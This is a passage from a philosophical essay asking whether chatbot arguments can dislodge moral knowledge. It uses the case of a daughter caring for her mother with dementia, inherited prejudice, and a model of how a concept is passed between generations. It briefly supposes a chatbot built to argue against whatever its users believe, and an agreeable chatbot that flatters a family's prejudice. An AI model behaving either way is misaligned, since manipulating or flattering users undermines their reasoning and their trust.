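Failing to answer an argument doesn't always remove a person's justification for a belief, though. The Greek philosopher Zeno argued that nobody can cross a room, because they must first cross half of it, then half of what remains, and so on without end. Most people can't say precisely what is wrong with this argument, but they still know that they can reach the door, and they are much surer of that than of any step in Zeno's reasoning. If the daughter were as sure that her mother needs her, she could reasonably say that the argument about forgetting must contain a mistake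 somewhere. Her position is weaker than that of someone crossing a room, because she has no equally simple way to show that she is right.

If she does find the mistake, she may end up better off. *Knowledge, Despite Evidence to the Contrary* recalls Plato's view that a person who knows the way to Larissa is less likely to go wrong than someone with only a true belief about it, because an explanation of why the belief is true makes it more stable. Once the daughter has seen that a visit can comfort someone who won't remember it, similar arguments will trouble her less. This is a good reason not to treat every temporary loss as harm.

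### Whether she may refuse to listen

If bad arguments can remove knowledge, it may seem sensible to avoid hearing them. The philosopher Saul Kripke turned this thought into a puzzle about dogmatism. According to *The Toxin and the Dogmatist*, he first presented it in a lecture at Cambridge in 1972 and published a revised version in 2011. Applied to the daughter, it runs as follows:

1. She knows that moving her mother would be abandonment.
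2. So she knows that any evidence against this is evidence against something true, and is therefore misleading.
3. People should disregard evidence that they know to be misleading.
4. So she may disregard any argument against her conviction, whatever it turns out to be.

The conclusion seems wrong, because knowing something shouldn't entitle a person to ignore every argument against it. Harman replies that new evidence can change what a person knows. Before the daughter hears the argument about forgetting, she may know that any such argument is misleading. After she hears it, she may no longer know that her conviction is true. In that case she also no longer knows that the argument is misleading, so she isn't entitled to disregard it.

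This explains why she can't dismiss an argument she has already heard, but it doesn't quite explain why she should listen to one in the first place. Kripke pointed out that a person who knows something can decide to avoid anything that might later make her lose that knowledge. By that reasoning, if the daughter knows today that she mustn't move her mother, she could delete the chatbot tonight.

Part of the answer is that people who only think they know something can reason the same way. The daughter whose conviction depended on a false belief about homes felt just as sure, and if she had refused to listen, she would never have visited. Refusing to listen preserves whatever a person already believes. In *Resistance to Evidence*, Mona Simion argues more generally that people have a duty to update their beliefs on available evidence, unless something else they know defeats it.

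But the daughter can take account of where an argument comes from. Suppose a developer has instructed a chatbot to argue against whatever its users believe, and it can produce a plausible case against 95% of true convictions and 99% of false ones. If she is 80% confident that her conviction is true, the mere fact that the chatbot has produced a plausible case against it should reduce her confidence to about 79%. She would have heard something plausible in either case. (The percentages are invented, but a good debater is in much the same position.)

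She should change her mind more if she finds evidence that she would be unlikely to find if her conviction were true. She could get such evidence by visiting the home, or by talking to someone who moved a parent there, whether or not they regretted it. She can also check the steps of an argument for herself, so she needn't choose between refusing to listen and giving in to whoever argues best. She could reasonably let the chatbot suggest things to find out, but refuse to settle the matter by debating with it late at night.

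### Whether stubborn people keep their knowledge

Maria Lasonen Aarnio (2010), in *Unreasonable knowledge*, argues that misleading evidence removes knowledge less easily than most philosophers think. In one of her examples, Suzy looks at a red object in ordinary light and knows that it's red. A reliable authority then tells her, falsely, that a red lamp is making it look that way. Suzy ignores the warning and still believes that the object is red.

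Most philosophers would say that Suzy no longer knows this. Lasonen Aarnio asks what has changed. Suzy still holds the belief because of what she saw, and her eyesight was working properly. She couldn't easily have been wrong about the colour before the warning, and the warning doesn't change that. If knowledge is belief that is safe from error, she still knows the colour.

Lasonen Aarnio still thinks Suzy acted unreasonably. Reasonable people follow policies that tend to give them knowledge across a wide range of normal situations, and ignoring reliable warnings is a bad policy because most such warnings are true. She compares Suzy to a mountaineer who makes the first ascent of a terrible route on Annapurna, but carries no spare gas and turns back dangerously late. Anyone who wants to climb many mountains should avoid that climber's methods, even though they worked this time.

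On this view, the daughter would keep her knowledge if she said, "I can't see what's wrong with that argument, but I'm not leaving her." She might deserve criticism for it, since people who talk like this are often wrong. So if the view is right, a chatbot can make a conviction less reasonable to hold without taking away the person's knowledge. But the daughter who gave up her conviction still loses her knowledge, because knowing something requires believing it.

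A study of users' ratings couldn't settle the dispute between Lasonen Aarnio and her opponents, because both sides would agree about what the daughter believes, how sure she is and whether she is being reasonable. They would disagree only about whether her belief counts as knowledge. In practice, it may matter more that the policy Lasonen Aarnio criticises is the one that protects prejudices.

### Prejudices that look like knowledge

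In a hypothetical wealthy household, the family can tell at once when a servant is being insolent. They learned this as children by watching how their parents reacted. They agree about new cases, although none of them could define insolence. Their judgments depend on what the servant does, so they call a maid insolent if she answers back but not if she lowers her eyes. They have a practice-embedded conviction with all the fine detail that seemed so valuable in the daughter's case, and it helps them keep their servants subordinate.

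This is the strongest objection to protecting local convictions. A trained eye for insolence feels the same to the person who has it as a trained eye for abandonment. The family's inability to argue for their view doesn't count heavily against it if Williamson is right about recognition, but their fluency in applying it can't count heavily in its favour either. Anyone who protects convictions because they are inherited, detailed and hard to put into words will also protect this one, which mostly harms the maid.

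Some philosophers would say the family doesn't know that the maid is insolent, because calling her insolent implies that she owes them silence, and she doesn't. Others would follow Williams's nonobjectivist model and say the family has some knowledge, but knowledge that nobody should regret losing. On the second view, the five questions might show that the family had lost moral knowledge, and we could still be glad of it. So finding a loss doesn't show that anyone should have prevented it.

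The daughter's own conviction may be partly prejudice. Suppose her aunts taught her that a daughter nurses her parents while a son pays for the medicine. She notices at once when a woman leaves a parent alone, but hardly notices when a man never comes at all. Somebody ought to ask her why the nursing falls to her and not to her brother. Williamson allows for this kind of correction, since people can use their recognitional abilities to form general principles, and then use the principles to correct those abilities when they detect a bias. If the daughter accepts that sons and daughters owe their parents the same, she will recognise more cases of abandonment than her aunts did.

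Pryor argues that thick concepts arise when a group picks out certain acts for praise or blame because doing so serves interests the group already has in regulating how people treat each other. This suggests another check, which is to ask whose interests a concept serves. The concept of insolence benefits the family and harms the maid. The concept of abandonment benefits frail parents, and later their children, if they have children of their own, but it places a heavy burden on the women of the family. Asking this identifies people whose opinion the aunts should hear, though it doesn't settle whether the concept is a good one.

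Protecting all of a community's inherited convictions would also protect its prejudices. Suppose a community has 100 such convictions, 60 sound and 40 prejudiced, and that conversations with a chatbot would dislodge 6 of the sound ones and 20 of the prejudices. Keeping the chatbot away would save 6 pieces of moral knowledge and preserve 20 errors. Nobody has measured the real numbers, but a critic of AI-assisted reflection would need some reason to think they are much less favourable.

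The critic can reply that a community has other sources of scrutiny besides the chatbot. If conversations with relatives, neighbours and the people a conviction affects would dislodge the same 20 prejudices and only 2 sound convictions, the community should prefer those conversations. This objection to AI-led scrutiny doesn't require special respect for tradition. It would also have suited Williams, since *The Ethical Philosophy of Bernard Williams* reports that he regarded critique as the central value of the Enlightenment and wanted people to have a critically reflective confidence in their way of life.

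AI-led scrutiny may be worse at telling sound convictions from mistaken ones. A chatbot can supply claims faster than its user can check them, as the political experiments showed. A mistaken neighbour misleads only a few people, but a chatbot talks to millions, so one bad argument could dislodge the same sound conviction in thousands of families.

Cosmos Institute's *The Artificial Spectator* gives another reason, drawn from Adam Smith. Smith thought that people judge their own conduct by imagining how it would look to an impartial spectator, and that they get better at this with practice. The essay argues that someone who asks an AI for the verdict moves the spectator outside herself and loses that practice. Like other versions of the deskilling argument, this one applies much less to a chatbot that asks the daughter how her decision would look to her brother, since she still has to imagine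 his view herself.

On the other hand, outsiders can see things that a community can't. Williamson mentions that the members of a society may be blind to its faults while noticing those of their neighbours. The maid is unlikely to tell the family at dinner what she thinks of the word "insolent", and their friends use it themselves. A chatbot has no job to lose, so it could ask the family how the evening looked to her. However, an agreeable chatbot might tell them that they had handled a difficult servant with great patience, which would leave their prejudice intact.

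Some inherited convictions are prejudices, so there is no good general case for shielding inherited convictions from questions, but a particular chatbot may still ask bad ones. To find out, researchers would have to compare how often different kinds of conversation lead people to give up sound convictions and how often they lead people to give up prejudices. They would need some convictions that almost everyone agrees about, such as that servants may refuse unsafe work, or that people shouldn't mock a dying man. Filial duty would be a poor place to start, since people disagree about which parts of it are sound.

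### Loss in one person and in a community

If the daughter loses her concept of abandonment, she can ring her aunts, who still have theirs, and ask them. Williamson defends this sort of deference too, arguing that it can be right to follow a wise person's advice without fully understanding it, particularly when the decision affects someone else. The daughter has then lost something she could learn again, like an emigrant's child who has forgotten a language her cousins still speak.

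An individual loss of moral knowledge can matter a good deal to one or two people even if the community as a whole knows as much as before, because moral knowledge is useful mainly to people who can act on it in time. The aunts know that somebody should sit with the daughter's mother in the evenings, but they live elsewhere, and the daughter has the key to the flat.

Harman thinks that someone who hasn't changed at all could also lose knowledge because of troubles in her community. In his example, assassins kill a political leader, and the leader's associates falsely announce on television that he survived. Jill misses the broadcast and reads a true report of the killing in a newspaper. Harman says that she doesn't know the leader is dead, because it is implausible that she should know only because she lacks evidence that everyone else has. If a saboteur had cut the wire to the transmitter,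 so that nobody outside the studio heard the announcement, she would have known.

Suppose everyone in a town except one aunt has heard the argument about forgetting, and none of them can answer it. If Harman is right about Jill, the aunt may no longer know that people with dementia need visits, even though she visits her sister every day and has never used a chatbot. Many people will find this hard to believe, and Harman admits that such examples are difficult to judge. It seems more natural to say that the aunt still knows, and that it is good for the town that she does.

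Williams was describing a loss for a whole society, and such losses depend on what children learn. Smith (2011), in *Perception and the myth of the moral given*, raises the worry that if people couldn't state their moral knowledge as principles, it would be hard to see how they passed it on to children. The daughter's childhood suggests an answer, since she learned from examples and from hearing her aunts disagree. But children can learn this way only if adults still use the concept in front of them. The Cosmos Institute essay makes a related point about a father whose small child asks why he can't take a toy from a friend who has two. A chatbot could explain why more clearly, but the father's clumsy attempt draws on what he knows about the child, and both of them may learn from it.

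A simple model shows how individual changes might add up. Suppose a child learns the concept of abandonment only if at least three of the five adults she sees most often still use it, and that these five are a random sample of the community. If 55% of adults use it now, the share will rise to 59% in the next generation, then to 67%, 80% and 94%. If only 45% use it now, the share will fall to 41%, then to 33%, 20% and 6%. A chatbot that led a tenth of all adults to drop the concept could therefore turn the rise into a decline, but it could have no lasting effect in a community where nearly everyone used the concept.

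The tipping point in this model is 50% only because of the assumption that three adults are needed. If two were enough, it would be about 13%. Nobody seems to know how many are enough for any real concept, or whether a child learns more from hearing their aunts argue once a year than from living with a silent parent. Children's relatives also aren't a random sample, so a few large families who see each other every Sunday could keep the concept for generations in a city that had otherwise given it up.

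The kind of change matters as well as how many people change. If a thousand families gave up the same sound conviction because of the argument about forgetting, the community would lose some knowledge, but one person who spotted the mistake could start to restore it. If the same families had instead come to think in terms of autonomy, there would be no mistake to spot. That would be much closer to the loss Williams described, particularly if they had compared the two concepts and no longer saw the point of the old one. Families who had just deferred to a chatbot would not have reflected on the concept, but their children might still fail to learn it.

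Researchers could look for such a loss by checking whether young adults sort cases the way older carers in their community do. Checking only for the word "abandonment" could mislead them, because young people sometimes keep a distinction but rename it. A 20-year-old who says that her cousin "ghosted" his father, and explains that the cousin pays the bills but hasn't eaten with him since Easter, probably knows most of what her great-aunts knew.
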